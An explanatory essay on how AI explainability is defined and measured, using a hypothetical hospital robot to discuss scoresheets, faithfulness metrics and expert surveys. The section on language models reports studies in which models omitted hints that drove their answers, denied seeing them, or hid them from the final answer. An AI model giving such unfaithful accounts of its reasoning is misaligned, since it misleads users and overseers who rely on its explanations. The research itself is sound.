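A designer needs to know what counts as having the required property, and Schor and colleagues found that this is often unclear. In late 2021 they surveyed 40 people who build or manage algorithmic systems and interviewed 22 of them. They showed each interviewee one of the first three user levels and one of two scenarios from the draft standard, either video moderation or credit scoring. Four found the level appropriate for the scenario, eleven found it appropriate only under certain conditions, and seven did not find it appropriate.

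One engineer considered level 1, which the draft worded as "accessible information including scenarios and general principles of operation". He said he couldn't answer yes or no to whether he had provided accessible information, because he didn't know who the users were, what they needed to know, or whether any of them had a disability.

The interviewees came mostly from the researchers' own networks and small technology companies, and neither scenario involved a robot. A requirement for a "why did you just do that?" function is easier to check, since an assessor can ask the robot. But the engineer's complaint applies to any requirement with a word like "accessible", because the assessor must first decide who it must be accessible to. The yes-or-no test works best for attributes that don't depend on what someone understands.

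The survey also casts doubt on the order of the levels. The standard expects each level to be typically harder to provide than the last. Yet 16 of 32 respondents found level 2, interactive training material, difficult to provide, compared with 11 of 31 for level 3 and 12 of 31 for level 4. Level 5 was the hardest, with 26 of 32 calling it difficult. A level that is harder to provide also isn't necessarily more useful. A nurse in a hurry might get more from a level 3 answer than from a continuous level 5 explanation.

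### The scoresheet, entry by entry

Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, think existing standards cover explanations in too little detail. For example, IEEE 7001 includes "why?" and "what if?" questions but not "why not?", and its user levels contain no separate check that an answer gives the real reason. They also object that an earlier scorecard by other researchers reduced each system to one number from 1 to 7. On their own sheet, an assessor ticks boxes, chooses between options and adds a few notes, without giving any numbers.

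The paper doesn't define explainability and gives no reason for leaving it undefined. An appendix does define the concepts that explanations contain, such as beliefs, goals and preferences.

*Access to code, data and people.* The first entries record whether the source code and any training data are available, and whether assessors can reach the system's developers and experts they trust in its field. Winikoff and colleagues suggest noting separately how quickly the developers reply and whether they might be reluctant to discuss weaknesses. These entries describe the supplier as much as the robot, so the robot would lose a tick if its supplier went bankrupt.

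The assessor then rates the *veracity* of explanations, or how reliable they are, as "high", "low" or "not applicable", and records what the makers have done to ensure it. Veracity is close to what other authors call faithfulness. Explanations deserve high confidence if the system generates them from the module that made the decision or from a log of what it did. If they come from a separate model, the makers need to show that it agrees with the module that made the decision.

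An assessor can also look for two situations in which the robot acts differently even though everything its explanation mentions is the same in both. Suppose the robot carries open cups at two o'clock on two days. It takes the long corridor on the first day, when the short one is wet, and the short corridor on the second, when it is dry. If the robot says it took the detour because the long corridor is quiet at two o'clock, but that corridor is equally quiet on both days, the explanation does not account for the change of route. The same check would catch "The cups are open", which is true and relevant but leaves out the wet floor. Because the check finds both incomplete and invented explanations, the assessor has to work out which kind it has found.

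Under global explanations, two boxes record whether the makers have explained how the system works and how well it works. A separate checklist divides the first into the system's structure and its process of operation, and the second into its performance, risks and limitations. If the system learned from data, the checklist also covers where the data came from and how the makers prepared it. For the hospital robot, "how well" would include how often its camera mistakes polish for water.

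*Features of local explanations.* Four boxes record whether explanations of single decisions can vary with the person asking, are interactive, indicate confidence, and indicate how far they generalise. If the robot's explanation indicated how far it generalises, the nurse could learn how long a detour the robot would accept, which she couldn't work out from the robot's rule. The robot counts a wet floor as 12 extra metres, so it could say that it prefers any dry route shorter than 22 metres.

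Under "Concepts", the assessor ticks the kinds of thing that explanations mention: examples, features, beliefs, events or sensor readings, goals, actions, preferences, values, or something else. Winikoff and colleagues include this because people explain their own behaviour by their beliefs and goals, and may find explanations in the same terms easier to follow. They count a factual statement about the environment, such as "money was available", as a belief. By that rule, "The short corridor is wet" reports a belief of the robot's, so the scoresheet treats it as a statement about the robot rather than the floor.

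*Question types.* There are eleven boxes. Four concern the past and four the future, and three are hypothetical.

| Type | A question for the hospital robot |
|---|---|
| Did? | Did you take the long corridor? |
| Why? | Why did you take it? |
| Why not? | Why didn't you take the short one? |
| Contrastive | Why did you take the long corridor rather than wait for the floor to dry? |
| Will?, with its own why, why not and contrastive | Will you come back the same way, and why? |
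| What if? | What would you do if the cups had lids? |
| How to be? | What would have to change for you to take the short corridor? |
| How to still be? | What could change without altering your route? |

The last two questions are closely related to definitions from logic. A contrastive explanation, as logicians define it, answers "How to be?", and a sufficient reason helps answer "How to still be?", since everything outside it can change without changing the outcome.

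The last attribute on the sheet is automation, which records whether the system generates explanations fully automatically, helps a person construct them, or leaves a person to construct them by hand.

### Six systems on the same sheet

Winikoff and colleagues filled in sheets for six very different systems, judging each as it was and not as someone might improve it.

| System | Reliability of explanations | What it can explain | Who puts the explanation together |
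|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, recommending things to do in Wellington | No information on any safeguards | Many types of question | The system |
| A generator of medical images | Not applicable | How and how well it works, but not why an image came out as it did | Nobody |
| A planning robot that serves coffee | High, from the planner's log | A broad range of questions | Developers, by hand |
| Simulated search-and-rescue drones | High, from logs | A range of questions | The system |
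| Teams of agents that learn by trial and error | High, from the module that chooses the behaviour | Their general policy, and three types of question | The system |
| A taxi scheduler | High for its planner | Its plans, but not the low-level actions | Developers, by hand |

The researchers expected ChatGPT to do rather badly, but it did quite well. When a user with one day and no car asked why it had left out a wine region, it replied that the region was about an hour's drive away and that going there would leave little time for the city. That is a good reason, but nobody outside the system could tell whether it affected the recommendation. Newer versions may give better answers, but the entry for veracity would still need evidence of where the answers come from.

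In the transcripts, the user asked ChatGPT why it hadn't recommended an ice-cream shop called Kafe Eis. ChatGPT gave four reasons to go there and suggested adding it to the trip, but didn't explain the omission. An assessor who ticks "why not?" because the system responds to such questions would miss this, so assessors need to read the answers.

The planning robot is nearly the opposite. Its log records what it did and why, so explanations drawn from it are reliable, but a developer has to find the relevant entries and write the explanation. An accident investigator may have a month to wait for that, but a nurse who has just watched the robot turn the wrong way needs an explanation sooner.

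The other cases fit the scoresheet a little less well. The teams of learning agents answer questions such as "When do the agents do this?", which Winikoff and colleagues match to "How to be?", but the answers describe likely behaviour rather than a particular run. If the hospital robot worked this way, it could tell the nurse that it usually takes the long corridor when the floor is wet, but she would still have to infer that the floor was wet today.

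In the taxi scheduler, one part learns which goals to pursue, a planner works out how to reach them, and a neural network carries out the steps. The planner produces a reliable log, but the neural network provides no explanation. An unannotated "high" for such a system would be seriously misleading. Winikoff and colleagues prefer to annotate a single sheet to show which part each answer covers, and to use separate sheets if that becomes too cluttered.

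### A sheet for the hospital robot

Suppose the hospital robot plans its routes on a map, logs the penalties it used, and turns the log into spoken answers. It uses a neural network to decide from camera images whether a floor is wet. The nurses need the explanations. The sheet might look like this.

| Entry | Answer | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | No | The supplier keeps it secret |
| Training data | No | This concerns only the camera |
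| Developers | Yes | They reply within two days |
| Domain experts | Yes | The porters know the corridors |
| Veracity | High for routes, not applicable to the camera | Answers come from the route planner's log |
| How it works | Yes | One page in plain English |
| How well it works | No | Nobody has published the camera's error rate |
| Customised | No | Everyone gets the same answer |
| Interactive | Yes | A nurse can ask a second question about the cups |
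| Confidence | No | The robot doesn't say how sure it is that the floor is wet |
| Scope | No | It doesn't say how long a detour it would accept |
| Concepts | Beliefs, goals, actions, preferences | "The short corridor is wet" is a belief |
| Question types | The four about the past | It can't answer "What if the cups had lids?" |
| Automation | Full | |

The hospital can act on several of these answers without anyone deciding whether the robot is explainable. It could ask the supplier for the camera's error rate, or for a spoken indication of confidence. It could also decide that nurses don't need to ask the robot hypothetical questions, and save the money.

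But filling in the sheet required a decision about the audience. Winikoff and colleagues don't divide the sheet by stakeholder, because interviews in earlier research showed that people move between roles. Yet they tell the assessor to identify the stakeholders and their goals first, since whether a description of how the robot works is adequate depends on what someone needs it for. One page in plain English may be enough for a nurse but useless to a certifier. Two careful assessors could therefore tick different boxes for the same robot if one had nurses in mind and the other certifiers. Writing the audience at the top of the sheet would help, and a hospital with several audiences may need several sheets. IEEE 7001 handles this more simply by giving each stakeholder group its own scale.

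### Why two profiles may have no ranking

Suppose a rival supplier offers a robot that drives the same way but has a chatbot attached. The chatbot answers all eleven types of question politely and immediately, but it never reads the route planner's log, and its veracity is low. The hospital wants to know which robot is more explainable.

One profile is clearly better than another if it is at least as good on every entry and better on at least one. Neither robot's profile is clearly better, because the first robot has better veracity and the second answers more questions. This will happen often. If a coin toss decided whether to tick each of eleven boxes on two sheets, the chance that one sheet had at least every tick on the other would be about 8 per cent. The first sheet is at least as good on a single box in three of the four possible combinations, so the chance that it is at least as good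 on all eleven is (3/4)¹¹, or about 4 per cent, and the chance is the same for the second sheet. Real attributes tend to occur together, so real profiles will be easier to compare, but the more entries a sheet has, the less often one system will be at least as good as the other on all of them.

A hospital can force a ranking by giving the entries weights. Let veracity count as 1 if it is high and 0 if it is low, and let the other entry be the share of the eleven question types that the robot can answer. If veracity has weight *v* and questions have weight 1 − *v*, then

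first robot = *v* + (1 − *v*) × 4/11,

second robot = 1 − *v*.

The first robot wins only if *v* is greater than 7/18, about 39 per cent. The robots are the same in either case, so the final score depends as much on the weights as on the robots. An accident investigator would probably put *v* near 1, and someone who only wanted fewer complaints from nurses might put it near 0.

Adding up scores also means that each new type of question raises the second robot's score, even though its answers are unreliable and each type gives it a new way to mislead the nurse. Winikoff and colleagues say that explanations which don't reflect the real reasons can be worse than none. A hospital could avoid this problem by rejecting any robot with low veracity before comparing the remaining entries. But that rule wouldn't suit everyone. A tourist who wants ChatGPT to justify suggesting a day of wine tasting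 can judge for herself whether it sounds pleasant, and needn't care how ChatGPT came to suggest it.

When a scale gives a system a single score, the choice of which attributes to value is harder to see. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, people can access an explanation while the system runs. At level 2, the system recognises when its behaviour needs explaining and offers the explanation unprompted. Level 5 covers all past, future and hypothetical behaviour, for every relevant group. A robot that answers any question a nurse asks but never speaks first doesn't reach level 2, while one that volunteers "The short corridor is wet" to explain its route does. Some nurses would prefer the first robot, but they couldn't identify it from its score.

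A combined score makes more sense if its purpose determines the weights. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) score explanation methods on several properties and weight each property by whether the Act makes it mandatory, partly required or optional. This gives each method a score from 0 to 1 for a given article of the Act. They present the score as an indicator of how well the method might comply with that article, not as a measure of its general usefulness. They assigned the property scores by comparing the methods with one another, so a hospital could use the results to decide that one method did better than another on the list, but not that either was good enough.

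Other recent documents treat the attributes separately. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) proposes a two-part card for explanation methods, in which one part describes the method and the other reports measurements against separate criteria. A technical specification from ISO/IEC (2025) sets out aims for each kind of stakeholder, including users, developers, auditors and regulators, and the properties of different methods.

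### Who has used the scoresheet

Winikoff and colleagues say that only they had used their sheet, and nobody else seems to have published an assessment with it since. They developed the sheet by defining entries, applying them and revising them, so it isn't surprising that the final version could describe the six systems they chose.

This matters most for the entries that require judgement. Two people will probably agree on whether the source code is available, but they might disagree on whether reliability is "high" or "low", the only two options, or whether a description of the robot's limitations is adequate. A simple test would be to have several people independently fill in sheets for the same robot and count how often they agree on each entry. Winikoff and colleagues propose a study with assessors of different roles and levels of experience, which would allow such a count.

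They also suggest using the sheet to specify requirements, as a bank might when it orders a system for deciding on loans, or a regulator might for a whole sector. They haven't tried this either. Disagreements that are harmless in a research paper would cost money here, because the supplier gets paid if the box is ticked. A contract that requires a robot to answer "why not?" questions would let a supplier deliver one that responds like ChatGPT did about the ice-cream shop. The hospital would do better to write down test questions, such as "Why didn't you take the short corridor?", and what a correct answer to each must contain.

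## Attributes of explanations, and whether they can be measured

Replacing "explainable" with a list of attributes helps only if the attributes are clearer. An assessor filling in a scoresheet still has to judge whether a robot's explanations are "reliable", and people may disagree about what that means as much as they do about "explainable". One way to make an attribute clearer is to say how to test it.

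### From defining to evaluating

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as a system's ability to explain or present things in a way people can understand. They rely little on this definition, and most of their paper is about evaluation. They complain that researchers judged interpretability by a sense of "you'll know it when you see it". Some showed that a system was useful and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a type of model interpretable, such as a list of rules, and then built the best model of that type. Neither approach would help a hospital compare a robot that has few rules with one that explains itself by citing similar past trips.

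They propose three kinds of evaluation:

- *Application-grounded* evaluation uses real people and real tasks. Nurses might work with the robot for a month while researchers count how often they wrongly turn it around. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the results with those for explanations written by people, such as an experienced porter.
- *Human-grounded* evaluation uses real people and simplified tasks. Volunteers might choose the better of two explanations, predict the robot's route, or say what would have to change for it to take another one.
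- *Functionally grounded* evaluation uses no people. A program measures a proxy for the quality of an explanation, such as the number of rules in it.

The proxy is easy to use, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that it works well. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that few papers include user studies, so researchers probably often skip these experiments.

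Doshi-Velez and Kim also argue that not every system needs explanations. A machine that sorts letters by postal code doesn't need to provide them, because people understand the problem well and trust the results. Explanations become useful when nobody can write down everything they want from a system. A hospital can specify how many cups its robot may spill, but it can't list every way the robot might obstruct a nurse.

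### Two tests of faithfulness

Faithfulness seems a good attribute to test without people, since it concerns how well an explanation matches a machine. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys the mathematics and collects more than twenty formulas for faithfulness. Many apply to explanations that list the facts behind a decision. A program removes some of those facts by setting them to a baseline value that stands for "nothing unusual", then checks whether the decision changes.

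Let *f*(*x*) be the system's output in case *x*. Two of the formulas are

sufficiency gap = |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with only the listed facts kept)|

and

comprehensiveness = |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with the listed facts removed)|.

The facts listed in a faithful explanation should be enough to produce the decision (a small sufficiency gap), and removing them should change the decision (high comprehensiveness).

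These two checks can disagree completely, though they sound equivalent. Suppose the hospital robot has a new rule. It takes the long corridor if the short one is wet and the cups are open, or if the short one is crowded and the robot is pulling a trolley. Today all four conditions hold. Let the output be 1 for the long corridor and 0 for the short one, and let the baseline be a dry, empty short corridor, cups with lids and no trolley.

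| Explanation | Output with only these facts | Sufficiency gap (lower is better) | Output without these facts | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet floor and open cups | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wet floor and crowd | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The explanation "wet floor and open cups" gets the best possible score for sufficiency and the worst for comprehensiveness, while "wet floor and crowd" gets the reverse. Logicians call the first a sufficient reason and the second a contrastive explanation.

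The better test depends on what the nurse wants. If she wants the robot to use the short corridor again, the explanation should mention the wet floor and the crowd, because dealing with both would change its route. If it mentions only the wet floor and the cups, she may have the floor dried, but the crowd would still make the robot take the detour. If she wants to know what was enough to cause a detour, "wet floor and crowd" is a poor answer, because a robot with lids on its cups and no trolley would have used the short corridor despite both.

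An explanation's score also depends on the baseline. Suppose the robot nearly always pulls a trolley, so an engineer makes "trolley" the baseline. A wet floor and a crowd are now enough for a detour, because the trolley stays in place when the program removes everything else. "Wet floor and crowd" then gets a perfect score on both tests, although neither the robot nor the explanation has changed.

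A list of all four facts would also pass both tests, and so would a list that added the colour of the robot. The tests therefore need a limit on length, which is a separate attribute. Subhash and colleagues call this attribute complexity or compactness, by which they mean the effort a person needs to follow the explanation.

Their survey was meant to clarify the terminology. They found that researchers gave different quantities the same name and also used several names for a single quantity. Some, for example, use "robustness" for what others call "stability" or even "fidelity". The sufficiency test appears in other papers as "pertinent positives".

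They classify comprehensiveness as a check for false positives, meaning irrelevant facts in an explanation, but this label can still mislead. In the table, "wet floor and open cups" lists only relevant facts, yet it scores zero because it leaves out the crowd and the trolley. Adding the robot's colour to "wet floor and crowd" wouldn't lower that explanation's score. The label makes more sense when every explanation must list the same number of facts, since an irrelevant fact then takes the place of a relevant one.

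### Completeness and robustness

"Completeness" covers at least three quantities. One measure that went by this name compares how well someone could find the right answer from an explanation's concepts alone with how well the model does:

(best accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (model's accuracy − accuracy of guessing).

Suppose the robot picks the same corridor as an experienced porter on 90 per cent of trips, and guessing would match the porter on 50 per cent. If the best predictor that uses only "wet" and "crowded" matches the porter on 82 per cent, these concepts score 0.8, because they account for 32 of the robot's 40 percentage points above guessing. Subhash and colleagues rename this measure "concept-faithfulness" because it checks only whether the explanation has left something out.

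Other authors call an explanation "complete" if it gives each fact a number and the numbers add up to the difference between the system's output and its output for the baseline. In the trolley example that difference is 1, so giving each of the four facts a quarter would pass. Giving 1 to the robot's colour and 0 to everything else would also pass, because only the sum matters. For Markus and colleagues, a complete explanation describes all of the model's behaviour, which neither of these measures requires.

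Robustness usually means that an explanation changes little when the case changes little. One formula takes the largest change in the explanation across nearby cases, and another takes the average change. Suppose an assessor tests two robots on 100 nearby cases and scores each change in the explanation from 0 to 1. Robot A's explanation changes completely in one case and not at all in the other 99, so its largest change is 1 and its average is 0.01. Robot B's explanation changes by 0.2 every time, so both figures are 0.2. Robot A is more robust on average, but robot B is more robust in the worst case. The worst case matters more if someone might tamper with the robot's camera to get a misleading explanation.

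An explanation can also be too robust. If the floor goes from just dry enough to slightly too wet, the robot changes its route, and its explanation should change too. If the robot said "The short corridor is wet" on every trip, its explanation would be perfectly robust but false whenever the corridor was dry. Subhash and colleagues therefore recommend making explanations only as robust as faithfulness allows.

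A good explanation of a neural network's output should change when what the network has learned changes. An engineer can test this by replacing everything the network has learned with random numbers and asking for the explanation again. If the new explanation looks like the old one, it can't have depended on what the network learned. Subhash and colleagues report that many researchers have found explanations that fail this test, including some that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered. The test is unusually convincing because it is hard to defend an explanation that fails it.

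### What experts ask for

None of these formulas shows which attributes people want. In *Explainable AI*, Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024) asked experts on medical AI this question in a Delphi study, which asks a panel the same questions in several rounds and shares the results between rounds. Of the 135 people invited, 39 took part. They were clinicians, AI developers, and researchers from fields such as psychology, philosophy and law. Only 18 answered both rounds, so the second panel included people who had not answered the first.

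Kyrimi and colleagues first showed the experts fragments of published definitions and asked how far they agreed with each. Many found this hard to answer and objected to the assumption that there is a single definition, because the right one depends on who needs the explanation and why. A vaguer definition did better in the second round, when 69 per cent rated their agreement at 5 or 6 out of 7. The researchers then used the experts' comments to write a final definition, but the panel didn't vote on it.

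The attributes caused much less trouble. The researchers took 21 from earlier papers, and 17 passed the first round because more than 70 per cent of the experts rated their importance at 5 or higher. The experts suggested one more. In the second round, the researchers called an attribute "important and critical" if at least 80 per cent of the experts rated it 5 or higher, and "desirable but not essential" if 60 to 80 per cent did. Each group had nine attributes, and none fell below 60 per cent.

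| Attribute | What it requires of an explanation | Rated 5 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose aware | It suits the purpose for which someone wants it | 97% |
| Comprehensible | It is clear and understandable to users | 94% |
| Communicates uncertainty | It shows how certain the prediction is | 91% |
| Faithful | It matches how the system turns inputs into outputs | 84% |
| Objective | It leaves little room for subjective interpretation | 81% |
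| Robust | It survives small changes that don't affect the output | 75% |
| Contrastive | It answers "Why *x* and not *y*?" | 72% |
| Counterfactual | It answers "What would happen if?" | 66% |

Of the 32 experts in the second round, only two more supported "objective", which counts as critical, than "robust", which doesn't. The ratings also mix importance with feasibility. Some attributes, such as giving causes, lost support partly because participants, especially developers, thought them hard to achieve for many models. That difficulty is a reason not to demand them from every supplier, but it doesn't make them less important to a patient.

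The experts may have agreed so readily because the attributes are vague. Hardly anyone would call comprehensibility unimportant, and two people can both rate it 7 while thinking of different users. The panel also approved of "selected" explanations, which don't give the complete cause of an event. This seems to conflict with Markus and colleagues' requirement that explanations be complete.

Kyrimi and colleagues also gave the experts two medical cases, each with two explanations. Most preferred the more comprehensible and informative explanation, 88 per cent in one case and 72 per cent in the other. After seeing these examples, they also asked for things that weren't on the list: pictures, possible actions, and details of the training data. They often wanted to ask the system further questions, although they had rated interactivity as merely desirable. Ratings of abstract attributes therefore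 don't reliably predict what people will want from an actual explanation.

### What people perceive in a robot

In *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024) asked ordinary people about particular robots. They wrote 64 statements about four planned dimensions: explainability, legibility, predictability and "meta-understanding", which is how well a person can picture the way the robot works. Participants rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7.

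In the first experiment, 322 people recruited online each saw one of eight picture stories about a robot on its way to a charging station. The stories covered every combination of high or low explainability, legibility and predictability. The researchers analysed which of the participants' answers to a set of statements were correlated, and dropped statements that were redundant or didn't fit. This left 26 statements in three groups, which they named Illegibility, Explainability and Predictability.

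All three changes to the stories affected the overall score. Explainability accounted for 18 per cent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, predictability for 8 per cent and legibility for 3 per cent. Each change also affected all three groups of statements. Making the robot more explainable raised its Predictability score more than making it more predictable did (12 per cent of the variation against 7 per cent).

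This is a problem for anyone who wants to measure the attributes separately. Roboticists have good reason to distinguish legible from predictable motion, since an exaggerated reach shows the goal sooner but looks less natural. The participants' answers don't separate the two as clearly. The experiment also can't rule out that the researchers changed explainability more than the other two attributes.

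The terms have also changed in meaning. Dragan and colleagues use "legibility" to mean how well a movement reveals its goal. The Illegibility statements include "The robot's overall functioning is a mystery to me" and "I cannot comprehend the robot's inner processes". A robot could make its goal obvious with every movement and still score badly on these statements.

In the second experiment, 901 people watched a video of a real robot, Pepper, behaving with either high or low transparency, and answered in English, German or Italian. The average scores for the two versions differed by 1.99 standard deviations, a very large effect. The difference was 2.91 for Explainability, 1.62 for Predictability and 1.13 for Illegibility. The questionnaire can therefore distinguish a robot designed to be clear from one designed to be opaque, but a hospital would usually be choosing between robots that are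 much more alike. Scores may also not be comparable across languages, because a statistical check found that people who perceived the same transparency might answer some statements differently depending on their language.

A more basic limit is that the questionnaire measures only perceived transparency. The Explainability statements cover whether the robot's explanations are clear, detailed and useful, but not whether they are true, which participants couldn't have known anyway. A robot that gave a false explanation, such as telling the nurse about a bed that wasn't there, might therefore score very well.

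### Whether language models give their real reasons

Researchers can test for such stories in language models, which write out reasons for their answers and which a supplier might attach to a robot as a chatbot. In one common test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert prefers answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researcher checks whether the model's stated reasons mention the hint.

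According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left out of their explanations what had driven their answers, with faithfulness rates as low as 25 per cent for some types of hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models used a hint in a question but denied seeing one. Both models in the Anthropic study came out in early 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

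*Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with more encouraging results. Three models trained to reason at length, QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than comparable models without this training. The experiment used only one set of questions and only hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user. DeepSeek-R1 appears in both sets of results, which are consistent because a model can be more faithful than comparable models and still leave out a great deal.

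The result also depends on which text the researcher reads. Reasoning models write a long private draft before the answer that a user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that models mention hints in the draft but omit them from the answer, and almost never do the reverse. A nurse who sees only the answer would get a less faithful explanation than an engineer who can read the draft.

In another test, researchers cut the written reasoning short or insert mistakes into it and see whether the model's answer changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes earlier work in which the answer often stayed the same, which suggests that it hadn't depended on the written steps. So faithfulness has competing tests here too, because a model could fail this test and pass the one with the hint if the hint fixed its answer as C before it wrote any reasoning,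 and the reasoning then mentioned the hint.

In one particularly clear test of faithfulness, a researcher asks a model to edit a text just enough to change the model's decision about it, then gives the edited text back to the model. If the decision stays the same, the model was wrong about what its decision depended on. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models did better on this test. One way of prompting the models led to smaller edits that were closer to the reasons people would give, but less faithful. Someone choosing a prompt by how sensible the explanations looked would therefore have chosen the less faithful one.

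*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit the explanations language models give of themselves, partly because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model chooses C in 10 of 100 runs without the hint and in 60 of 100 with it. If the hint never changes a C to another answer, about 10 of those 60 answers would have been C anyway. A model whose explanations were perfectly faithful would then credit the hint in only about 50 of the 60, or 83 per cent. This is a good reason to repeat each question many times, but random variation can't easily explain a rate as low as 25 per cent.

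An explanation might also help people even if it isn't faithful. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people who saw a model's explanation were better at predicting its answers to altered questions. How much the explanations helped depended on how the researchers altered the questions and whether people or other language models made the predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also argues that such explanations help predict a model's behaviour.

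These researchers had to decide what counts as a hint, a changed answer and a mention of the hint, but none of them needed a general definition of explainability. Other researchers can repeat the test using the same criteria or challenge those criteria.

### Whether the problem has only moved down a level

A sceptic could reply that faithfulness, with more than twenty formulas, also lacks an agreed definition, and that dividing explainability into attributes only gives researchers more terms to agree on.

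A test of a narrow attribute can show clearly that an explanation fails. Suppose the robot tells the nurse, "If the cups had lids, I would take the short corridor." She can put lids on the cups and send the robot off again under otherwise identical conditions. If it takes the long corridor, the explanation was wrong, whichever theory of explanation she prefers. The test with random numbers is similar. Tests of faithfulness can conflict, as they do for the robot with the trolley, but two people who run them will still get the same four scores. If they disagree about which score matters, they are disagreeing about what the nurse needs to know, and they can ask her.

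This answer is more convincing when a system fails a test than when it passes. A chatbot that mentions every planted hint may still leave out an influence that nobody thought to plant, so passing shows only that it mentions the influences people tested. The answer also requires agreement that the test measures the attribute. If *From Plausible to Actionable* is right, a language model could fail a test of faithfulness for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness.

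Measurement works least well for the attributes that the Delphi panel valued most. "Purpose aware" and "comprehensible" ranked near the top, while "robust" and "counterfactual", which are much easier to test, ranked lower. Researchers can test whether an explanation is comprehensible by asking people to predict what the robot will do, but they must first choose the people, the predictions and the pass mark. Those choices raise most of the questions that made "explainable" hard to define.

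Lists of attributes also differ according to who made them. Subhash and colleagues looked for properties with a mathematical formula and ended up with four main ones: robustness, faithfulness, compactness and homogeneity, meaning that explanations are equally good for different groups of people. Kyrimi and colleagues' final list of 18 has nothing that clearly corresponds to homogeneity, though a patient from a minority group might care about it a great deal. Their study didn't include patients, and none of the 17 regulators they invited replied. They did invite researchers whose papers they had searched for attributes, so some of the experts may have been rating their own suggestions.

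A supplier who chose the list would have a reason to include only what its robot can do. A hospital can limit this by letting nurses, patients and accident investigators add entries before it sees any robots. They will probably notice that "What if?" questions are missing from a list more easily than they would notice what a definition of explainability leaves out.

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest using data to identify the attributes. Researchers would build a large table with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns, and record in each cell how well people did the task with that method. A program could then search for properties that successful methods share. Doshi-Velez and Kim admit that this would be expensive, since every cell needs an experiment with real users, and ten tasks and ten methods would take a hundred experiments. Researchers would also have to choose the tasks,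 and if none involved a nurse in a corridor, the attributes she needs might never show up.
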